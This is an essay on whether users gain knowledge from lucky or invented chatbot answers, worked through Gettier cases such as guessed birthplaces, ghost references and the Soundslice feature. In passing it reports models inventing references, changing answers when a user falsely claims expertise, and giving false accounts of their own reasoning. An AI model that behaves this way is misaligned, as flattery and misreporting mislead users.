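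Learning that models sometimes invent things is not enough to cancel a good track record, just as readers can be justified in believing a newspaper they know sometimes prints mistakes. The justification depends on how often the model is known to invent answers to questions of this kind. Without web search, even the 2026 models that Topaz and colleagues tested invented references about a third of the time. A user who knew this would not be justified in believing an unchecked reference from such a model. If the article happened to exist, her belief would be true but unjustified, as the objection says. But a user who had never heard of such figures, and whose own checks of references had gone well, could be justified in believing the same reference.

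A warning can also undermine the justification for believing one answer but not another. Suppose the user knows that models are reliable about famous people but often guess about obscure ones. She is then justified in believing "Honolulu" but not "Portland", and neither belief is a Gettier case. But a user who knows only that the model is usually right has the same reason to believe both answers, so a lack of justification cannot explain why she knows one and not the other.

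A critic could insist that she is not justified in believing either. In that case, nobody could learn where Obama was born just by asking a chatbot, however accurate it was. Magnus claims only that it is unclear how we should use chatbots, and says his survey does not prove that they are untrustworthy. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is far less accurate than current models.

The objection also applies to fewer cases as models improve, because users have more reason to believe the models' answers. If a model is right about 99 out of 100 obscure birthplaces, even a well-informed user is justified in believing its next answer. If that answer is a lucky guess, she is in a Gettier case, though better models produce fewer lucky guesses.

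### Knowledge of poor quality

The philosopher Stephen Hetherington would accept that the user's belief is justified and that it is true by luck, but would still say she knows where Johnston was born. He sets out this view, the Knowing Luckily Proposal, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*. Gettier's Smith nearly had a false belief about the man with ten coins, so he nearly lacked knowledge, but nearly lacking knowledge is compatible with having it. On this proposal, Smith's knowledge is of unusually poor quality because he ran a greater risk of not having it. Hetherington thinks this sounds odd only because luck of this kind is rare, so we are not used to thinking of knowledge this way.

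In *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem* (2016), Hetherington calls a Gettier case "helpful" if the odd circumstance helps to produce the justified true belief, and "dangerous" if the circumstance only threatens that belief. This is close to Pritchard's distinction between intervening and environmental luck. The lucky guess about Johnston is a helpful case. Hetherington also complains that philosophers often prejudge the question by describing the belief as lucky, or even as not knowledge, when they introduce the case.

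He and Pritchard took opposite sides in *Can Knowledge Be Lucky?* (2013), a debate in a collection on epistemology. In *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, Pritchard (2013) accepts that people can be lucky to get their evidence, as when someone overhears a reliable remark that she would have missed a moment later. He thinks only veritic luck rules out knowledge. In his example of veritic luck, someone sees a cardboard sniper in a window, left over from a film promotion, and concludes that there is a sniper in the building. She is right only because a real sniper is hiding behind it.

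Hetherington objects that such explanations leave out part of the case. Pritchard says that the belief about the sniper could easily have been false, because the real sniper might have arrived late. But the real sniper is as much a part of the case as the cardboard one. The belief is true whenever both are present, and without the real sniper there is no Gettier case to explain. Similarly, the user cannot be wrong whenever the model answers "Portland" and Johnston was born there.

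Pritchard could reply that if we hold fixed whatever makes a belief true, no true belief could have been false, even one based on a coin toss. Hetherington can answer that a coin toss fails to give knowledge because it gives no justification, but he still has to explain why "Honolulu" is better knowledge than "Portland" when the user has the same justification for both. His answer, that she ran a greater risk with "Portland", is close to Pritchard's idea of safety. He and Pritchard largely agree about what is wrong with the user's belief, but disagree about whether that flaw stops her from knowing.

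Pritchard's example of a woman who drinks pure water that someone nearby might easily have poisoned gives his view some support. He says that if she found out how lucky she had been, she would not claim to have known that the water was pure. Similarly, a user who found out that the model had guessed would probably say "I didn't really know that", not "I knew it, but only just". Hetherington could reply that the user no longer knows because the discovery removes her justification. But she would also deny that she had known before the discovery, and the loss of her justification does not explain that.

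### True belief and nothing more

Crispin Sartwell went further in 1992 and argued that knowledge is simply true belief. On his view, the aim of inquiry is to believe what is true, and justification is a means to that aim, not part of it. The user wanted to find out where Johnston was born and now has the right answer, so on this view she knows it.

Sartwell does not count lucky guesses as knowledge because, as *Defining Knowledge* explains, on his view a guess is not a belief. A belief has to belong to a system of related beliefs. This excludes someone who picks "Portland" at random on a quiz, but not the user. Although the model guessed, she is convinced that Johnston was born in Portland and may infer other things from this, such as that Johnston was born in Oregon.

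Sartwell therefore has to say that she knows, and would have to say so even if she had never checked an answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a problem that Plato raised for this view. A skilful speaker or hearsay may lead a jury to a true belief about a case, but the jurors do not seem to know what happened. A fluent chatbot could persuade someone in the same way. Hetherington avoids this problem because he still requires justification.

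### What people say about such cases

Both sides appeal to what we would naturally say about such cases, but philosophers' judgments may not be typical. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people of East Asian or Indian descent were more willing than European Americans to say that the person in a Gettier case knows. Later work, including Kim and Yuan's 2015 repeat of the test, has not supported this difference.

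In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), Machery, Stich and colleagues tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, in their own languages. In one story, a man's wife has not come home, so he phones a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a woman with her name. The patient is someone else, but his wife is in another hospital. In all four countries, people judged that some justified true beliefs were not knowledge. A second study, conducted in 17 languages at 24 sites in 23 countries, again found that this judgement was widespread.

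The hospital story is the closest of these to the user's situation. The man asks a normally reliable source about a particular person and gets an answer that has nothing to do with her, but his conclusion from it is true.

Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and luck*, tested which kinds of luck affect whether people attribute knowledge. Across four experiments, participants were much less willing to attribute knowledge when a lucky event changed the explanation of why the belief was true, but they were surprisingly tolerant of luck that only threatened to change it. In the first experiment, which resembled the fake barns, they found no clear difference between a story with lookalikes nearby and a matching story without them. The guess about Johnston involves the first kind of luck, because her birthplace matches the answer by coincidence, so these results suggest that most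 people would deny that the user knows.

Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment on a much larger scale, with 4,724 participants in 19 regions. They used three stories, and each participant judged both ordinary and Gettier-type cases. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases. The difference was smallest for the story from the 2015 study, and about the same size as in the original experiment, so the earlier team may have missed a small effect. Because the difference varied between stories, results for squirrels or hospitals may not carry over to chatbots.

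None of these experiments involved an AI source, and nobody seems to have published one that tests lucky answers from a language model. In a simple version, researchers could tell participants about Johnston and vary whether the source recalled or guessed her birthplace, and whether the source was a model or a librarian. They should also ask participants whether the user had good reason to believe the answer. Otherwise, participants who simply distrust chatbots would appear to be sensitive to luck.

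Even clear experimental results would not settle the philosophical question. Hetherington suggests that philosophers may be applying a demanding, technical concept of knowledge, and that asking whether a belief is "really" knowledge encourages people to say no. But the experiments make it harder to argue that only philosophers deny knowledge in Gettier cases.

### Whether a model has beliefs

Šekrst doubts that models have the beliefs that a Gettier case requires. One reason is that people can revise a belief when they meet strong evidence against it, whereas the usual remedy for a model's hallucinations is a newer and better model. Models do change their answers during a conversation, but often for bad reasons, such as a user's false claim to be an expert.

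For the sake of argument, Šekrst also considers treating a model's predictions as beliefs and its training as their justification. On one version, a hallucination is a prediction that the training data do not justify. A lucky "Portland" would then be true but unjustified, so it would not be a Gettier case for the model. But if the training process as a whole is the justification, "Portland" is as well justified as "Honolulu", and the Gettier problem arises again.

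*Defining Knowledge* includes a 2024 survey in which Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people whether language models can know things. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. The table leaves out those who were undecided or gave unclear answers.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
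| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The survey is small, and the respondents had the models of 2024 in mind, so it is mainly of historical interest. Among philosophers, the most popular definition of knowledge, with 62% in favour, was that it comes from intellectual virtue, which is close to Sosa's view. Among computer scientists, 57% agreed with this definition and 52% with the definition of knowledge as true belief. The survey did not mention Sartwell's requirement that beliefs fit together, so those who agreed with the second definition were not necessarily endorsing his view.

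Fierro and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. They conclude that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge is true belief in Sartwell's sense, because its answers contradict one another, but that it does know this if knowledge is justified true belief, because it could correctly explain why platypuses are mammals.

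### Instrumental knowledge and luck

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2026) proposes that models can have "instrumental knowledge", which requires that an output is true, that the model has an instrumental belief in it, and that a reliable process produced it. Paul developed an earlier version with Ilker Yildirim. In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that this earlier version treats language models as agents. They also resist the idea that a model's appropriate outputs are evidence that it has inferred the structure of its task. A lucky answer somewhat supports their caution, since a single correct output may show nothing about what information the model has.

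A lucky answer of "Portland" meets the first of Paul's three conditions because it is true. Whether it meets the second depends on how demanding instrumental belief is. If a model instrumentally believes whatever it consistently answers, a model that always says "Portland" meets the condition. A stricter standard might require much more confidence in "Portland" than in any other city. That would exclude a model that barely favours "Portland" over "Seattle", but it would not exclude every confabulation, because models can be confident without having any information, as with the height of the made-up Mount Silverhorn.

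The third condition raises the generality problem again, because whether the process is reliable depends on how it is described. If it is described as "answering factual questions", it may be reliable, and the lucky answer about Johnston counts as instrumental knowledge. The answer does not count if the process is "answering questions about people on whom the model has no information", which is unreliable. Paul could therefore exclude lucky guesses without mentioning luck by describing the process narrowly enough.

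But a narrow description does not exclude answers that a model recalls accurately but that are true by luck. One example is the answer about Lee, the mayor who lost her office and won it back after the model's training. Recalling who holds an office may be a reliable process if mayors seldom change, but this answer is true only because Lee happened to return. Zagzebski's recipe therefore works against instrumental knowledge too.

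Paul's account therefore needs a further condition to exclude luck, unless she allows that instrumental knowledge can be lucky. That may be easier to accept than Hetherington's claim about people, since instrumental knowledge is not meant to be the ordinary human kind. But it would then be a mistake to infer that a user who believes the model's answer also knows it. The model would have instrumental knowledge that Lee is the mayor, but the user would still be right only by luck.

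## Cases on which the diagnoses disagree

If a model guesses that Johnston was born in Portland and happens to be right, the user does not know it on any of the four accounts. She falsely assumes that the model had the information. Johnston's birthplace does not explain her belief, the belief could easily have been false, and no competence explains why it is true. In other cases a belief has only some of these faults, and the accounts differ on whether it is knowledge.

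### A real reference among invented ones

Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) introduced the best-known example of environmental luck. Henry is driving through the country and points out a barn. The barn is real and he sees it clearly, but he is in a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. If one of these had stood in the same spot, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman thinks most of us would say that Henry knows he sees a barn until we hear about the fakes, and would then withdraw the claim. He admits that his own causal theory cannot explain the change, because the barn causes Henry's belief whether or not there are fakes nearby. He proposes instead that people know something only if they can distinguish it from the relevant alternatives, and that the fakes make a fake barn a relevant alternative.

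A user is in a similar position if a model often invents references but has correctly recalled the one it gives her. She would have no reason to doubt it if the earlier references she checked were real.

Suppose a model that often invents references gives a user a real one, and she believes that the paper exists. On the view that knowledge cannot rest on a falsehood, she can know this, because the model did have information about the paper. She would fail to know it only if she reasoned from a broader false claim, such as that nearly all of the model's references are real. The paper's existence also explains the model's answer, since the model learned of the paper from texts that cite it. Safety gives a different verdict if her method is to trust this model's references, because that method could easily have given her an invented one, but her belief is safe if her method is to trust references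 that the model recalls.

Sosa and Pritchard disagree about Henry. Sosa (2010), in *Replies to My Critics*, distinguishes animal knowledge, which is apt belief, from reflective knowledge, which also requires an apt belief that one's first belief is apt. Sosa holds that Henry has animal knowledge because his good eyesight explains why he is right. But Henry would have thought he knew even if he had been looking at a fake, so he does not know that he knows. Sosa says the same of the teacher who saw Tom Grabit steal a library book, provided the teacher could easily have heard the mother's false story. But in a footnote that *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology* quotes, he denies even animal knowledge to someone misled by Nogot and his Ford.

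Pritchard agrees that Henry is using his ordinary ability to recognise barns. He compares Henry to a pianist playing in a room that is surrounded by water and has walls that could give way at any moment. She could easily have been underwater, where she couldn't play, but she is playing as well as ever. Pritchard still denies that Henry knows he sees a barn, because the belief is unsafe.

Most people seem to side with Sosa. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues found in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* that members of the public attributed knowledge to people in Henry's position, though less readily than in ordinary cases. Older participants were less willing to do so. In experiments by Turri and colleagues and by Hall and colleagues, nearby lookalikes made little or no difference to whether participants attributed knowledge. Even specialists in epistemology tend to attribute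 knowledge in such cases. None of these experiments involved a language model, but they make it hard to claim that Henry obviously lacks knowledge.

How close the fakes are also matters. Goldman asks whether a fake barn would be a relevant alternative if the only fakes were in Sweden. A model's inventions about obscure topics may be just as remote from a question about a famous paper. The type of tool matters too. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from dedicated academic search tools, which retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each citation. He found that these tools almost never invent references, so a person using one is like a driver in a district with hardly any fake barns.

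In the hardest version, the model could just as easily have invented a reference at the same point in its answer. Sosa discusses a similar case, in which someone looks at a red surface in white light. A joker controls the surface and the lighting, and could just as easily have shown a white surface in red light, which would have looked the same. Sosa still grants the viewer animal knowledge.

The user seems to know that the paper exists, even in this version. The model had the information and used it, and the references it might have invented played no part in her belief. She does not know that she knows, so she has good reason to check the reference. Our reluctance to say that she knows may come from judging the model as a source. Pritchard draws on Edward Craig's suggestion that people developed the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. A model that often invents references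 is a poor informant about them, even when it passes on something it learned.

### An invented answer that never changes

A guess usually gives an unsafe belief because the model could easily have guessed something else. But a model may make the same guess every time. Suppose a model gives Portland as the birthplace of anyone from Oregon it has no information about. It does this on every run, however the user words the question, and would still do it if its training texts had been slightly different. Suppose also that Johnston's parents had lived in Portland all their lives, so she could not easily have been born elsewhere.

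The user's belief that Johnston was born in Portland could not easily have been false, because neither the model's answer nor the fact could easily have been different. But she has no more information about his birthplace than if she had guessed. She is like a visitor to a museum storeroom who reads the temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. The heating system always keeps the room at 20, so the visitor will be right every day, but the thermometer would show the same figure in a freezer. Unlike in Temp's case, nobody is adjusting the room to match the reading.

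A defender of safety could describe the user's method more broadly, as believing the model's answers about people from Oregon whom it has no information on. Many of those people were born in Salem or Eugene, so the method could easily have led her to a false belief. The broader description gives the right verdict, but only because of other people's birthplaces. If she asked only about members of a family who were all born in Portland, she could not easily get a false answer, but she still would not know where any of them was born.

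Sensitivity, the older condition that Pritchard rejects, does exclude this case. If Johnston had been born in Seattle, the user would still have believed "Portland". But sensitivity also excludes beliefs that seem to be knowledge. In one of Pritchard's examples, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes a few minutes later that it is in the basement. If the bag had caught on something, he would still have believed this. Pritchard thinks Ernie still knows where the bag is, provided the chute is in good order and the bag could not easily have caught.

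The other three accounts deny that the user knows, for the same reasons as when the guess varies. A consistent habit of naming Portland is not an ability to find out where people were born. The three accounts seem right, because making a guess repeatable does not connect it to the person it is about.

Models sometimes repeat their inventions, as *GhostCite* found for references, so asking again will not always expose a guess. A better check would be to ask about other people from Oregon whose birthplaces the user can look up. If the model answers "Portland" for all of them, this suggests that it defaults to Portland for people from Oregon.

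### A sum that could not have been false

In an earlier example, a model reached the right answer to 17 × 6 through two errors that cancelled. The user's belief that the product is 102 could not have been false, because 17 × 6 is 102 in every possible world. If safety required only that the same belief be true in nearby worlds, a belief in any correct mathematical answer would be safe, however the model reached that answer.

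The usual remedy is to consider other beliefs that the user could easily have formed. Bin Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* compares two versions. Pritchard counts every belief formed on the same basis, while Williamson counts beliefs in similar propositions formed on a similar basis. Both versions exclude Pritchard's broken calculator, since its user could easily have believed that 12 × 13 was 157. They also exclude the model's answer if its errors vary from run to run, since on another run it might have made only the first error and answered 108.

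But suppose the model makes the same two errors whenever anyone asks for 17 × 6. It will always answer 102, so to find a false belief we have to look at other multiplications. Suppose it always takes 7 × 6 to be 48 but makes the second error only when adding 60 and 48. It will then work out 27 × 6 as 120 + 48, or 168, when the correct answer is 162. The user's belief about 17 × 6 is therefore unsafe if we also count what she would have believed about 27 × 6.

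Counting too many other beliefs would rule out ordinary knowledge. In an example from Bernecker that Zhao discusses, Mia asks a customer in a football bar how a World Cup match ended. The customer knows it was a draw and tells her so. The bar's customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about the score, and this one could easily have told her a false score instead. Mia still seems to know that the match was a draw. Likewise, the user of a model that recalls titles but guesses years can know that a paper exists even if the model could easily have given her the wrong year.

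One reply is that two propositions are similar only if they answer the same question. "156" and "157" both answer "What is 12 × 13?", whereas "It was a draw" does not answer "What was the score?" This preserves the verdict that Mia knows. However, "What is 17 × 6?" and "What is 27 × 6?" are different questions, so the rule makes the consistent model's lucky answer safe again.

Zhao argues that no choice of neighbouring beliefs will get every case right, starting with an example from the philosopher José Zalabardo. Roger's friend Novak says he works for the British intelligence service MI6. Novak is reliable except that he wrongly believes MI6 secretly keeps human brains alive in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. To protect the secret, he always tells Roger that it does not. Roger believes him and is right, but only because Novak's lie cancels Novak's mistake. Yet Roger could not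 easily have formed a false belief from what Novak says, because keeping such brains is technically impossible, Novak would always tell the same lie, and he is right about everything else.

Roger could easily have formed one other false belief by asking whether Novak believed what he was saying, because Novak would have said yes. A defender of safety could count this belief and conclude that Roger does not know. But Zhao compares Roger with the pupils of Stella, a creationist teacher who prepares her lessons from reliable sources and teaches that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her school requires her to tell pupils that she believes what she teaches. Most philosophers think that her pupils know what she has taught them about evolution, although they could easily have formed the false belief that she believes it. Counting that kind of error against Roger would also make the pupils'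 beliefs about evolution unsafe.

A defender might reply that Roger trusts the claim because he thinks Novak believes it, whereas the pupils trust the curriculum. Zhao changes the story so that the pupils' parents have told them that Stella knows everything she teaches. The pupils still seem to know what she teaches them, because her lessons are reliable regardless of what she believes.

Language models are more like Stella than like Novak. If models have no beliefs, a user who learns "Honolulu" from one could easily think, falsely, that the model believes it. If that error ruled out knowledge, she would know almost nothing she learned from a model. But if we ignore that error, models can produce cases like Roger's. Suppose a model has memorised a misprint that gives 17 × 6 as 112, and a bug in the display software changes that answer to 102. The model gets every other multiplication right,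 so the user always sees true answers, but this one is true only because the second error corrects the first.

The other three accounts imply that she does not know, and this seems right. Their verdict is the same whether two errors cancel or a bug corrects a misprint, because it does not depend on whether she could have received a wrong answer.

Such cases may be uncommon, as they were in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues. Running the same sum many times would show whether the model's errors vary. Trying similar sums would show how wide a range of sums we have to consider before the user's belief counts as unsafe.

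### A right answer with a false explanation

A user asks whether pasta takes longer to cook high in the mountains. The model answers that it does, which it learned from many cookery texts, but gives colder mountain air as the reason. The real reason is that water boils at a lower temperature there.

She cannot know the explanation, because it is false. It may also lead her into other errors, such as expecting the pasta to cook at the normal speed on a hot day. Whether she knows the answer depends on what convinced her.

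If she believes the answer because the model has a good record, all four accounts allow that she knows it. Her belief does not depend on the false claim about cold air. Altitude's effect on cooking led people to write about it, and their texts led to the model's answer. The model could not easily have given the opposite answer, and its answer was right because it recalled the fact competently.

Suppose instead that she does not trust the model's answers on their own and believes this one only because the explanation makes sense to her. Her belief rests on a falsehood, so on the first account she does not know. Montminy's test gives the same result, since she would have no justification left if she learned that the explanation was wrong.

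The explanatory account seems to allow that she knows. The model recalled the answer and produced the explanation to support it, so the fact that pasta takes longer is still part of why she is convinced. Whether her belief is safe again depends on how we describe her method. It is probably safe if her method is "believe the model's explanations about cooking" and the model rarely gets cooking questions wrong. It is unsafe if her method is "believe whatever explanation sounds right", because bad explanations can easily support false conclusions.

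On the competence view, credit for the user's true belief has to be divided between her and the model. The model recalled the answer competently, but the user mistook a bad explanation for a good one. Even if people can share credit for a success, it is hard to see why she should get any here, since her belief is true because the model was competent, despite her own misjudgement.

A user persuaded only by the model's explanation does not seem to know the answer, because the explanation gives it no support. This verdict is less clear than it is for a guess, since her belief has a real connection to the fact. In practice, many users probably rely on both the model's record and its explanation. They can know the answer, because they would still have good reason to believe it without the explanation.

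Studies of unfaithful reasoning test models, so they do not show how common each kind of user is. To find out, researchers could tell people that an explanation was wrong and ask whether they still believed the answer, and why. They should distinguish false explanations of the subject from false reports of the model's own process, such as a claim that it carried the one.

### Invented references that acquire index entries

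An answer can also be false when the model gives it and later become true because people act on it. References are an example, though it is easy to misidentify what becomes true.

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes how nonexistent papers get into Google Scholar. When Google Scholar finds a reference that it cannot match to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION". This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but it also creates entries for invented ones. Tay examined one such entry that had gathered 43 citations. When he asked a free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that cited it.

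Chatbots may not have started that example. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have garbled a real reference that others then copied. But Zhao and colleagues found a large increase since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. According to *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026), a researcher called Williamson traced the citations of an article he never wrote and found that a growing number of papers treat it as a source.

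In these cases, Google Scholar has an entry for a paper that does not exist. A user who believes that the paper exists has a false belief, and more citations cannot make it true, so it cannot be a Gettier case. However, the claim that Google Scholar lists the paper can become true.

Suppose a model invents a reference and adds that Google Scholar lists it, when it does not. A user believes both claims. Over the next year, other people receive the same reference and cite it, and Google Scholar creates an entry for it. The user's belief about the listing is now true, but she does not seem to know it. She relied on the model having information about the listing, and it had none. The entry does not explain her belief, and the model showed no competence in predicting what other people would copy.

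Goldman's early causal theory has more trouble here, because it allows the fact and the belief to share a cause. The model's tendency to produce this reference caused both the entry and her belief. Goldman can deny that she knows only because she is wrong about how the entry and her belief are connected. Whether her belief is safe depends on how many people receive the reference. If only a few do, they could easily have checked it and left it out, so her belief could easily have stayed false. If thousands do, an entry may be almost certain to appear, and her belief would then be safe.

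Someone who comes to believe that the paper is listed after the entry appears can have a better basis for that belief. If she sees the entry in Google Scholar, she knows that it is there, though she may wrongly conclude that the paper exists. She could also learn of the entry from a later model that had learned of it from its training data. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's invented references from published papers. Tay doubts that older human errors influenced models in this way, because each would have been such a tiny part of the training data.

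### The feature that ChatGPT described

A clearer case comes from Soundslice, whose software turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play and edit. Holovaty (2025), who works on the product, describes the case in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*. He began to see screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the company's error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in plain text. PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development* reports that about five to ten of these arrived each day for a month or two. Holovaty found that ChatGPT was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it, although Soundslice had never supported this. The company considered adding disclaimers but built the feature instead.

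Anyone who believed ChatGPT before the launch had a false belief. Most people who tried to use the feature presumably found this out. But suppose one user never tried, never heard about the launch and went on believing ChatGPT. Her belief became true on the day of the launch, although nothing about her or her evidence had changed.

She does not know that the feature exists. Her belief rests on the false premise that ChatGPT had information about it, and the feature cannot explain a belief that she formed before anyone had thought of building it. ChatGPT's answer was false at the time, so its competence does not explain why her belief is true. Her belief is also unsafe at first, because Soundslice could easily have chosen the disclaimers instead of building the feature. Once the feature has existed for several years, it is harder to say that her belief could easily be false. Safety might then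 imply that she has gradually come to know about the feature without learning anything.

A statement can make itself true and still give people knowledge. When a station announcer decides that a train will leave from platform 4 and says so, the staff send the train there. Passengers who hear the announcement know which platform the train will leave from, because the announcer controls what happens. ChatGPT had no such control over Soundslice. If the company had a firm policy of building whatever ChatGPT described, a user who knew this could know that the feature was coming. A user who didn't would be like Temp, whose hidden helper keeps his beliefs true.

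Whether users who ask after the launch learn that the feature exists depends on where the model's answer comes from, even if the wording is the same. If the model has learned nothing new and repeats its old invention, they don't learn this, and are in the same position as someone reading the thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. The answer is true and may be quite safe, but it would have been the same if Soundslice had built nothing. If the model searches the web and finds the company's description of the feature, all four accounts allow that the user knows.

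The table gives each account's verdict on whether the user knows the true answer. The verdicts apply to a user who relies on the assumption that the model had the information, since a user who makes no such assumption may not be relying on a falsehood.

| Case | Falsehood | Explanation | Safety | Competence | Most plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled reference from a model that often invents them | Knows | Knows | Depends on the method | Knows, for Sosa | Knows |
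| Invented answer that never changes, about a stable fact | Does not know | Does not know | Knows, unless the method is broad | Does not know | Does not know |
| 17 × 6, the same errors always cancel | Does not know | Does not know | Knows, unless other sums count | Does not know | Does not know |
| False explanation, user trusts the model's record | Knows | Knows | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| False explanation, user relies only on it | Does not know | Knows | Depends on the method | Probably does not know | Does not know |
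| Soundslice, user believed before the launch and still does | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know at first, may know later | Does not know | Does not know |
| Soundslice, user asks after the launch, model repeats its invention | Does not know | Does not know | Knows, if the feature is well established | Does not know | Does not know |
| Soundslice, user asks after the launch, model finds the feature online | Knows | Knows | Knows | Knows | Knows |
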